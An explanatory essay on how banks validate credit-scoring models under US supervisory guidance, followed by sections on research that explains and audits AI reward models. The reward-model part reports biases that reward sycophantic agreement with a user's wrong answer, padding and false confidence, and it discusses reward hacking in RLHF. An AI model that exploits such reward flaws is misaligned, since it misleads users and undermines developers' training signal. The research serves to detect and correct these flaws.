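The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 on April 4, 2011. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), concerns the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on incorrect or misused models. For example, a credit model may contain a coding error, or a bank may misuse a sound model of how homeowners repay by applying it to students.

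A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the same guidance in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the full text. The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. These people need the skill to follow the mathematics. They also need independence, because someone whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason to approve it, and enough standing in the bank that managers act on what they find. The regulators suggested judging their standing by results, such as cases in which the bank changed a model after validation.

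The regulators did not think a bank could rely on a model's users to check it. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may believe a model is safe just because its decisions seem to be working well for the bank.

Evaluating conceptual soundness, one of the three parts of validation under the guidance, means examining the model's design. A validator reads the developers' documentation, examines their choice of inputs and method, and checks whether the data represent the customers the bank will score. The validator also changes inputs slightly to see whether the score moves by a reasonable amount, and changes several together to look for unexpected interactions. These input changes resemble an intervention test of an explanation, but they test whether the model itself behaves sensibly.

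Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate and complete, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that customers and products haven't changed in ways the model can't handle. They also compare the model's predictions with those of another model, which the guidance calls benchmarking. They study overrides, cases where a loan officer disregards the score. If the overrides usually turn out well, the model probably leaves out something the officers know.

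Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. One form, back-testing, uses results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Developers usually also test a model on a holdout sample, a set of records they set aside from their original data. The regulators considered these tests important but not a substitute for back-testing. A holdout sample normally comes from the same period as the rest of the data, so it shares whatever was unusual about that period.

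### One credit model from inventory to back-test

Suppose a bank wants a new model for credit card applications. It enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it is using, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and how long the bank expects it to stay valid. The bank needs the inventory because it can't validate a model it has lost track of. The inventory can also show that several models rely on the same data and might fail together.

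The developers take accounts opened in 2022, follow them for two years and hand over the finished model in late 2024. The validator finds two problems. When an applicant's credit utilisation rises from 49% to 51%, with everything else unchanged, the predicted risk of default jumps from 4% to 9%. Almost all the accounts in the data belong to people who applied at a branch, but the bank plans to use the model for online applications.

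The developers can smooth out the jump, but they cannot fix the second problem, because the bank has had few online customers to learn from. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that finds a significant deficiency should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it fixes the problem. This bank caps online customers' credit limits at $2,000 for now. It starts using the model in January 2025 and reviews it at least once a year.

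In January 2027, the bank has two years of results for the first 10,000 accounts:

| Predicted risk group | Accounts | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 65 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 156 |
| High | 2,000 | 11.5% | 230 | 299 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 520 |

If the model were right and defaults were independent of each other, the total would fall between about 360 and 440 in 95% of cases. The actual total was 520, far above that range. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so the bank has to work out whether the model is wrong or the economy got worse. Defaults were 30% above the prediction in all three groups, which a general downturn might produce. An excess only among online customers would have pointed to the weakness that the validator found.

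The model still ranks the groups correctly. A bank that checked only the ranking, for example with the AUC, could see nothing wrong while losing 30% more loans than planned. The regulators recommended using a range of tests because some are better at checking ranking and others at checking the size of the predictions.

Validation is harder for banks that buy a score from an outside company, because the seller may not let them see the code. The 2011 guidance still called for these banks to validate their own use of the score. They could rely more on changing the inputs and watching the score, comparing it with other models, and checking it against their own customers' repayment records.

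### The revision of April 17, 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge, but is less demanding of banks in several ways.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
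| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than how the bank organises the work |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are scarce, with other controls in place | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

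The largest change may be that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer rely on the argument that examiners will object if the bank goes ahead.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk to adverse financial consequences. A model that rejects creditworthy applicants costs the bank some profit, but much of the harm falls on the applicants. Under the new definition, a validator could reasonably leave that harm to others, such as the bank's fair-lending staff.

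The only kinds of AI the guidance excludes are generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies left them out because both are new and changing quickly. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision would therefore fall outside the guidance. Machine-learned credit scores that produce a default probability are still covered, and the agencies suggest measures of interpretability as one way to assess a model whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate.

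The OCC announced the change to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing rules that did not fit large language models but objects to replacing them with nothing. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion and argues that banks now have to govern their riskiest and least understood systems on their own. This seems right about the guidance, but ECOA and other laws still apply to a bank's decisions whatever tool it uses.

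FinRegLab published a framework for managing machine-learning credit models in the same month. Its summary, *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), says these models can capture relationships that depend on the rest of a borrower's record. That could reduce mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay, but the models are more complex to build and run. FinRegLab has no authority over banks, but its framework may be useful to them because it deals specifically with machine learning in lending, while SR 26-2 sets out general principles for many kinds of model.

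### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The agency uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI, following a recent executive order. The framework is for examiners assessing how a bank uses AI in its ordinary business, including credit decisions.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes six areas for examiners to consider: what the bank permits a system to do, what would happen if it failed, the controls on it, who is accountable for it, how the bank would recover from a failure, and the evidence that the controls work. A bank may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. This is sensible because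 a simple model that refuses mortgages can do more harm than an advanced one that sorts emails.

The framework creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports objections that Better Markets published on November 23. The group said the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs its AI work, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a refusal. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework also neglects the ultimate responsibility of a bank's board and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category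 of risk.

The OCC gave explanations some attention. Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. The framework also acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain, and states that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. However, none of this directs an examiner to check the reasons for a sample of refusals against the model. The CFPB's examinations of car lenders showed that regulators can find problems by looking at how lenders choose their reasons, so the objection has some force.

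Basil's complaint about inconsistency also has some basis. The OCC told examiners that banks do not need to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but the section on accountability suggests that boards may set one.

### Evidence from the Upstart monitorship

Outsiders can't easily tell how well validation works, because banks rarely publish their validation reports. The most detailed public account of independent tests on a working credit model comes from Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. The tests were narrower than a full validation because they concerned discrimination, but they raised many of the same questions.

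Upstart's model used information about applicants' education. In February 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that this could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges or colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the group's findings. In December 2020, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart gave the monitor's team, which included statisticians, access to its data.

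Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor then looked for inputs that were close stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age. It found none, although some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older. The monitor tested inputs one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several of them into a stand-in.

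The monitor also compared approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. The monitor considered a gap large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90, and the ratio for Black applicants was. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four public reports, such gaps are not unusual in credit models and do not prove that a lender broke the law. But they are a reason to look for another model that serves the lender about as well with a smaller gap.

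The monitor found a model that would probably have qualified, but by the time it finished the analysis, Upstart had replaced the model under test. The monitor could only recommend that the company apply the same methods to later versions. Anyone who validates a model that its developers update often will have this problem.

### Where the monitor and Upstart disagreed

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller gap. Upstart split its loan data into equal slices and measured a model's error on each slice after training it on the others. The company compared two models slice by slice and preferred the one with consistently lower error. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance, and accepted any alternative whose average error fell within that range.

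These tests can conflict. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five slices, and the alternative is 5 points worse on each. Upstart's test would reject the alternative because it did worse on every slice. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor's test would accept the alternative's average of 505. In the monitor's view, Upstart had already shown that it could tolerate that much variation when it chose to use the existing model.

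Upstart's method is better for finding out which of two models is more accurate. The monitor asked whether the difference would matter in practice, which is closer to the legal question, but its answer depended partly on how many slices the tester split the data into. With five slices, the monitor calculated a range of 10 points either side of the average, and it estimated that with 15 the range would be nearer 5 points. A lender's legal duties should not depend on the number of slices, although in this case it did not change which alternative the monitor would have picked.

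The monitor also tested whether a small difference in accuracy would last. It trained two models on about four years of loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce the gap for Black borrowers. On held-out loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the other model's. On loans from the first three months of 2019, its error was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better on two of five slices.

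The monitor could not use Upstart's full model, and it chose which inputs to remove using data that ran to early 2021, so the fairer model benefited from information about the test period. The result still suggests that a lead in accuracy on old data can mostly disappear when borrowers and conditions change.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including testing for gaps before every model update and limiting inputs that could reveal an applicant's age. It rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy because its business depends on banks and investors who care a great deal about precise predictions. According to a release on the end of the monitorship, Upstart offered its own method for reducing the gap, which the monitor did not validate. After an earlier report, the company told National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval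 disparities*) that lower approval rates for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem caused partly by credit scores.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative model if it must match the existing model's performance exactly. Developers have tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will look slightly worse.

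The monitorship is good evidence that skilled outsiders with access to a model can find things its owner had not acted on and improve how the owner tests it. The monitor had two of the three things that effective challenge requires, skill and independence, but it lacked the power to make Upstart accept its most important recommendation. In July 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test, which weakened the legal argument that the monitor had relied on.

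### How lenders' behaviour broke default models

The monitor's experiment covered a few years in which conditions shifted fairly gently. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders changed how they chose borrowers, and models built on earlier loans became unreliable.

Mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to be packaged into bonds, a practice called securitisation. The investors who bought the bonds saw a few facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not what a loan officer might learn from talking to the applicant, such as that the applicant's employer was about to close. A lender that plans to sell a loan has much less reason to find out such things than one that will keep it, because the information doesn't raise the sale price.

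For example, suppose 100 applicants look identical on the reported facts, but 50 have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other 50 have insecure jobs and a 20% chance. A lender that checks job security approves all of the first group and 10 of the second. It expects 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 defaults on 60 loans, a rate of 7.5%. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 7.5% default rate for people with these reported facts. If the lender later stops checking jobs and approves all 100, the expected rate rises to 12.5%, two-thirds higher than the model predicts, even though no applicant has become riskier.

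Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders based interest rates more on the facts they reported to investors and less on anything else. A default model fitted to the earlier loans underpredicted defaults on the later ones. In a 2009 version of the paper, the errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the home's value, or little documentation of their income. A conversation with a loan officer would have added the most information about these borrowers.

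An and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages made in 2003 and used it to predict defaults on similar loans made in 2006. The model underpredicted those defaults by roughly 40%.

Lenders' behaviour did not cause all of that. Some mortgage researchers think default models worked about as well as anyone could expect once house prices fell, and that analysts' mistake was failing to foresee such a large fall. Default models have also failed in periods when private companies securitised hardly any mortgages, so securitisation can't be the only cause.

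The pattern of errors only partly separates the two explanations. Falling home prices would also do the most damage to people with large loans relative to their homes' value, since they are the first to owe more than the home is worth. The errors for borrowers with little documentation are stronger evidence that lenders had stopped checking. Both probably happened, and each made the other worse.

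### Lending around a score of 620

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) looked for more direct evidence in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They used a mortgage-market rule of thumb that made loans easier to sell to investors if the borrower scored at least 620 on FICO, the most widely used brand of credit score in the US. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if their loans perform very differently, the cause is probably how lenders treated them.

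Among loans with little documentation, the number securitised roughly doubled at the cut-off score of 620. Loans to borrowers just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than loans to those just below, although a higher score should mean lower risk. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders screened applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loans easily.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agreed that lenders screened less carefully above 620, but argued that the cut-off came from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages. The guidelines advised lenders to look harder at applicants below 620, and lenders did so for loans in general. Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in defaults at cut-offs where the share of loans that lenders sold did not jump. If they are right,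 the comparison at 620 does not show that securitisation made lenders careless.

This dispute matters more for banking policy than for validation. On either account, lenders checked borrowers less closely once their scores reached the cut-off, which made the score a worse guide to risk near that point. A model could have predicted repayment well for people who had all gone through the same checks and still have been wrong about these borrowers.

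### Paying to share someone else's credit history

Borrowers adapted too. A cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, who may use the card but does not owe the debt. The account can then appear on that person's credit report with its full history. Parents often do this for their children, and spouses for each other.

In the 2000s, companies began selling the same advantage. They paid people with old, well-managed cards to add customers they had never met to their accounts, and the customers' scores rose. Most of these customers never used the card, so the new entry in their file didn't reflect how they handled credit.

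Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO scores, announced in 2007 that its next scoring model would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade in them, but it would also have hurt spouses and young people with genuine connections to the account holder. Regulation B was another obstacle because it requires lenders that consider credit history to include certain accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company said the new model would count authorised-user accounts after all, but would limit the benefit of bought ones.

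A scoring model can use authorised-user accounts without difficulty as long as most authorised users are relatives of the account holder. Sharing an account with a responsible parent may well predict something about how a person will handle money. Once people can buy authorised-user status, it predicts less, and the scores of honest authorised users become less reliable too.

### Why tests on old data missed this, and how soon outcomes could show it

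A holdout sample could not have revealed any of these changes. If an analyst sets aside a fifth of the loans made in 1999, those borrowers went through the same careful checks as the rest, so the model will predict their defaults well however badly it later does on loans made in 2006. Varying the inputs to see how the score changes would not help either, because the formula stayed the same while the kind of person behind a given set of inputs changed.

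Back-testing does use newer loans, but it takes time. In the invented card example, the bank got its first full result in January 2027, for a model built on accounts opened in 2022. If lenders had changed their habits in 2025, the bank would have used a faulty model to approve people for about two years before the back-test was complete. The regulators warned in 2011 that if a credit model doesn't keep up with changes in underwriting, a bank can make costly decisions before the model's performance visibly declines.

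They recommended "early warning" measures for models with long forecast periods. A bank might count how many borrowers are 60 days late within six months of getting a loan. Suppose the usual share is 1%, and careless lending raises it to 1.5%. With 10,000 new loans, the bank would normally expect about 100 late borrowers, give or take 10, so 150 would be a clear sign of a problem. A bank with 500 new loans would expect 5, give or take about 2, and could easily overlook 7 or 8. A large bank could therefore notice the problem about 18 months sooner than with a two-year back-test, while a small one might have to wait for more loans.

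A large bank can miss the signal too in good times. When house prices are rising, a borrower who can't keep up with the payments can often avoid default by selling the home or refinancing. Careless lending then looks safe until prices stop rising, when several years of bad loans may fail together. SR 11-7 describes validation as especially important in good times, because risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

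A validator can look for changes in behaviour before any loans go bad. An unusual number of applicants just above a cut-off suggests that people are aiming for it, as does a sudden rise in authorised-user accounts. In mortgage lending, a validator could have checked whether loan officers still turned down applicants who looked acceptable on paper. None of these signs proves that a model has failed, but each appears months or years before a default. The same approach might help with reward models, since a language model also adapts to the score used to train it.

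Whoever looks for these signs also needs a reason to care about them. A lender that sold its mortgages could most easily know that it had stopped checking applicants' jobs, but it lost little if the investors' models were wrong. The investors had a strong reason to test those models because they would bear the losses, but they could see only what lenders chose to report.

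## Experiments on explaining reward models

Explaining a credit score starts from a list of inputs, such as account age and card balances. A reward model's input is a piece of text with no such list, so anyone explaining why one answer scored above another first has to decide which features of the text could count as reasons.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers in the bank J.P. Morgan's AI research group, uses 15 attributes chosen in advance, including correctness, clarity, verbosity and harmlessness. For each attribute, a language model rewrites the higher-scored of two answers to make it worse and the lower-scored one to make it better, and the reward model scores the new versions. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the higher-scored answer vague lowered its score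 but left it ahead of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. For this pair, harmlessness affected the reward model's choice more than helpfulness did.

The method closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that researchers have proposed for credit refusals. Its weakness is the fixed list, because entries like "clarity" are too broad to show a developer what to fix, and a list written in advance can't reveal a preference that nobody thought of.

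### Adding and removing a behaviour

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, is the closest counterpart to a system that generates reason codes. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and writes several short explanations of why the reward model scored one answer higher. The explanations don't come from a preset list, and each names a single behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

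The test of an explanation has four steps:

1. A language model checks that the higher-scored answer clearly shows the behaviour and that the lower-scored answer doesn't. It also picks out the short phrases where the behaviour appears.
2. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and changes as little else as possible. The score should rise.
3. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scored answer in the same way. The score should fall.
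4. The explanation passes if both scores move in the expected direction.

This is an intervention test, like the one Blattner and colleagues ran on credit models. In one case, a user asked for a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit to be sorted into predators and prey. An answer that labelled each animal separately scored 5.1, and one that used a single sentence scored 1.4. Adding labels to the weaker answer raised its score by 1.2, and removing them from the stronger one lowered its score by 0.8, so the explanation about labels passed the test.

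He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs of answers that the explainer had not seen in training. The table shows the results for FsfairX, an open reward model built on Meta's Llama 3. The last two rows are for the most successful version of the explainer.

| Source of the explanations | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method of Jiang and colleagues | 27% | 28% | 21% |
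| GPT-4o, asked directly | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer, after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The best version passed both tests 41% of the time on one other reward model and 45% on another. Edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The published percentages fit counts out of about 900, the total number of explanations generated, so explanations that failed the check in step 1 seem to have counted as failures. That would help explain why the contrastive method did worse than chance, since both answers in a pair often share a broad attribute like clarity. The comparison is also a little unfair to that method, which was built to find changes that reverse the reward model's choice.

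Even with the best explainer, about half of the explanations failed at least one test. This matters less to a developer than it would to a borrower who was refused credit, because a developer can test every explanation and keep the ones that pass.

### What passing the test leaves open

Passing the test shows only the direction of the two changes. An explanation passes if the score moves by 0.01, and the test does not measure how much of the gap between the answers each explanation accounts for. One user asked what colour red and blue make. The better answer scored 1.1 points higher, and the explainer attributed this to its direct wording, cleaner format and lack of padding. Removing these one at a time lowered the score by 1.2, 1.9 and 3.3 points. Each drop is larger than the whole gap, partly because the three explanations describe much the same thing, so a lender could not use numbers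 like these to rank reasons.

An explanation can also pass when the decision it describes is bad. Another user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. Both answers were wrong. One worked step by step to 24 and scored 4.8, and the other only stated 4 and scored 2.4. The explanation was that the reward model favoured the step-by-step solution. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation seems right, and a developer who read it alongside the answers would learn that this reward model rewards visible working even when the working is wrong. Similarly, a lender could truthfully cite the age of an applicant's car as a reason for a bad credit decision.

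### When a rewrite changes something else

The test assumes that a rewrite changes only the named behaviour, and one published example shows how easily this can fail. A user asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation was that the reward model favours answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored answer was muddled, mentioning cattle's wings before denying that cattle could fly. The rewriter made it more direct by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also cleared up the muddle, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from directness. The rewriter made the other answer less direct by putting its explanation before the statement that cattle cannot fly, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This edit changed little else, so the fall is better evidence that the reward model favours directness.

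To check the quality of their rewrites, He and colleagues had two language models rate the rewrites for 50 pairs of answers on whether they made the intended change and left the rest alone. The average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, but the other gave similar ratings. Pointing the rewriter to specific phrases helped mainly with removal, raising GPT-5-mini's average rating from 8.0 to 9.3.

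High ratings from a language model are only partly reassuring, because a change that looks trivial to a judge may matter to the reward model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this on the same FsfairX model. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score, and added spelling mistakes. They then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

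Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the new version back into one that begins with a vowel, and the researchers compare the two rewrites:

effect of a feature = r(rewrite with the feature) − r(rewrite without it)

Both rewrites of the film review had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as it should be. The method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and if those changes shift the score by the same amount whatever the feature's value.

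RewardExplainer's test uses a single rewrite in each direction. Requiring both to succeed gives some protection against unintended changes, because a rewriter that tidies every text makes the adding test easier to pass but the removal test harder. This doesn't help when the unintended changes raise the score in the adding test and lower it in the removal test. Combining the two methods would be a sensible next step, though it would require more rewriting.

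### An explainer trained on the test that grades it

He and colleagues trained RewardExplainer in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of answers. In the second, it wrote several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers ran the adding and removal tests on them. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model towards explanations like those that passed and away from those like the ones that failed. The second stage raised the rate of passing both tests from 32% to 48%.

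The explainer may have learned which explanations tend to pass, whether or not they explain the score gap between the two answers being compared. Suppose that adding supporting detail to almost any answer raises its score and removing it lowers the score. An explainer could then do well by mentioning supporting detail whenever one answer has more of it, even if the reward model scored that answer higher mainly because it was correct. The test would not detect this, because it shows only that the score responds to a behaviour, not that the behaviour caused most of the gap.

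The researchers used different OpenAI models to produce the rewrites in training and in the final evaluation, so the explainer can't simply have learned one rewriter's habits. They also reported two measures that they had not trained it on. A language model rated the quality of the explanations, and the average rose from 1.33 to 1.65 out of 2. A language model also read each explanation and guessed which answer had scored higher, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 92%. The second result is limited evidence because the explainer already knows which answer scored higher when it writes the explanation. A correct guess shows that the explanation describes a difference between the answers, but not necessarily the one that affected the score.

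The most independent evidence comes from using the explanations to repair reward models. He and colleagues looked for explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model had disagreed with people. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six suspicious patterns in 50 pairs, including padding, needlessly polished wording, and confidence ranges that make an answer look well calibrated. They added these patterns to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. The model's score on a benchmark of answers that exploit such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7.

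Ordinary preference data in the same quantity raised the score to 76.2, so the explanations themselves added about 2.5 points. They added 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a stronger model from Skywork, a developer of open reward models. These gains are small, but they suggest that at least some explanations identified real faults.

### Searching for general biases

Explaining one comparison at a time is a slow way to find out what a reward model gets wrong in general. Christian and colleagues instead gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Google's Gemma each scored about 256,000.

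In one small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the lowest-scoring included "blacks", alongside slurs and words for murderers. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued references to several groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If raters usually reject answers that abuse a group, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to any mention of that group. The models also overvalued common words, and their rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer.

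Hardly anyone wants a one-word answer to a question like this, so the scores don't measure how often such a bias affects ordinary answers. The method is still valuable because it covers every possible one-word answer. A developer testing only a checklist of biases would probably not have thought to include this one.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which makes it easier to tell when a preference is a mistake. For all five, moving the correct answer among positions A to D changed the results, by between 2% and 28% depending on the model. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A reward model with this bias against uncertainty favours confident answers whether or not they are right.

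To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five reward models then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a much newer one reached 58%.

They also found a less obvious bias towards particular language models' writing styles. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to one model is probably written in a similar style to that model's. In a sample of 4,800 answers, this measure's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1, ignoring sign, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. These correlations are weak, accounting for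 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. A developer could easily miss them, since nobody reading the answers would notice that one sounded slightly more like a particular model.

People may like a feature that a reward model favors, so the model's sensitivity to it is not always a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with people. It used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, and the four models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half of the time.

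The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can pick up a slight tendency like this and exaggerate it. Test data contain similar patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the label. A reward model that had learned little more than to spot apologies could do well on those questions.

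### How large the length bias is

Researchers have studied length bias more than any other, and their results depend heavily on how they measure it. The simplest measure is the correlation between an answer's length and its score. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculated it on a benchmark whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for one they had designed to resist such biases.

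| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Correlation of score with length, where worse answers are longer | 0.49 for a standard model, 0.12 for theirs |
| Fein and colleagues | Correlation of score with length on RewardBench 2 | 0.61 for an older model, 0.27 for a recent one |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | How often models chose the longer of two rewrites | 60% |
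| Fein and colleagues | Accuracy with concise and wordy versions of the same correct answer | The older model favoured wordy answers; several recent ones penalised them |

A correlation can exaggerate length bias, because longer answers are often better. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than with a simple comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that much of the reported length bias is an artefact of the simpler method. They also examined a reward model intended to correct FsfairX's biases, including length. It had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

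Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a correct answer of about 480 words for each. Comparing the correct answers is the most informative test because both are equally right, so a reward model without length bias should prefer each to the wrong answer equally often. Several recent models preferred the long correct answer less often than the short one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. A single figure for "length bias" could therefore lead a developer to correct a fault that the model no longer has.

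### Looking inside a reward model

Researchers who have a reward model's internal weights can also look for reasons in its calculations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for this. The last step of a typical reward model is simple:

r = w · h + b

Here h is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. The model builds h by adding the outputs of its components, so the reward splits exactly into a contribution from each one, much like the points on a scorecard. The models Nadaf studied have 64 main components, two in each of 32 layers.

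Nadaf ran intervention tests to check whether the contributions identified the components that mattered. In each test, Nadaf recorded one component's activity while the model processed the worse answer, inserted it while the model processed the better answer, and measured the change in the reward. The contributions did not predict the effects. If large contributions went with large effects, the correlation between the two rankings would be close to 1, but it averaged −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for another model, ArmoRM.

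In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer contributed 5.6 points to the gap between two answers, more than any other, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping the activity of a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Other parts of the network can often make up for a change near the end, but all later layers depend on the first. A swap in the first layer is almost like changing the text, so its large effect doesn't make the component a useful explanation. Attribution in credit scoring has a similar problem, since a factor's share of the gap can differ from the effect of changing that factor alone.

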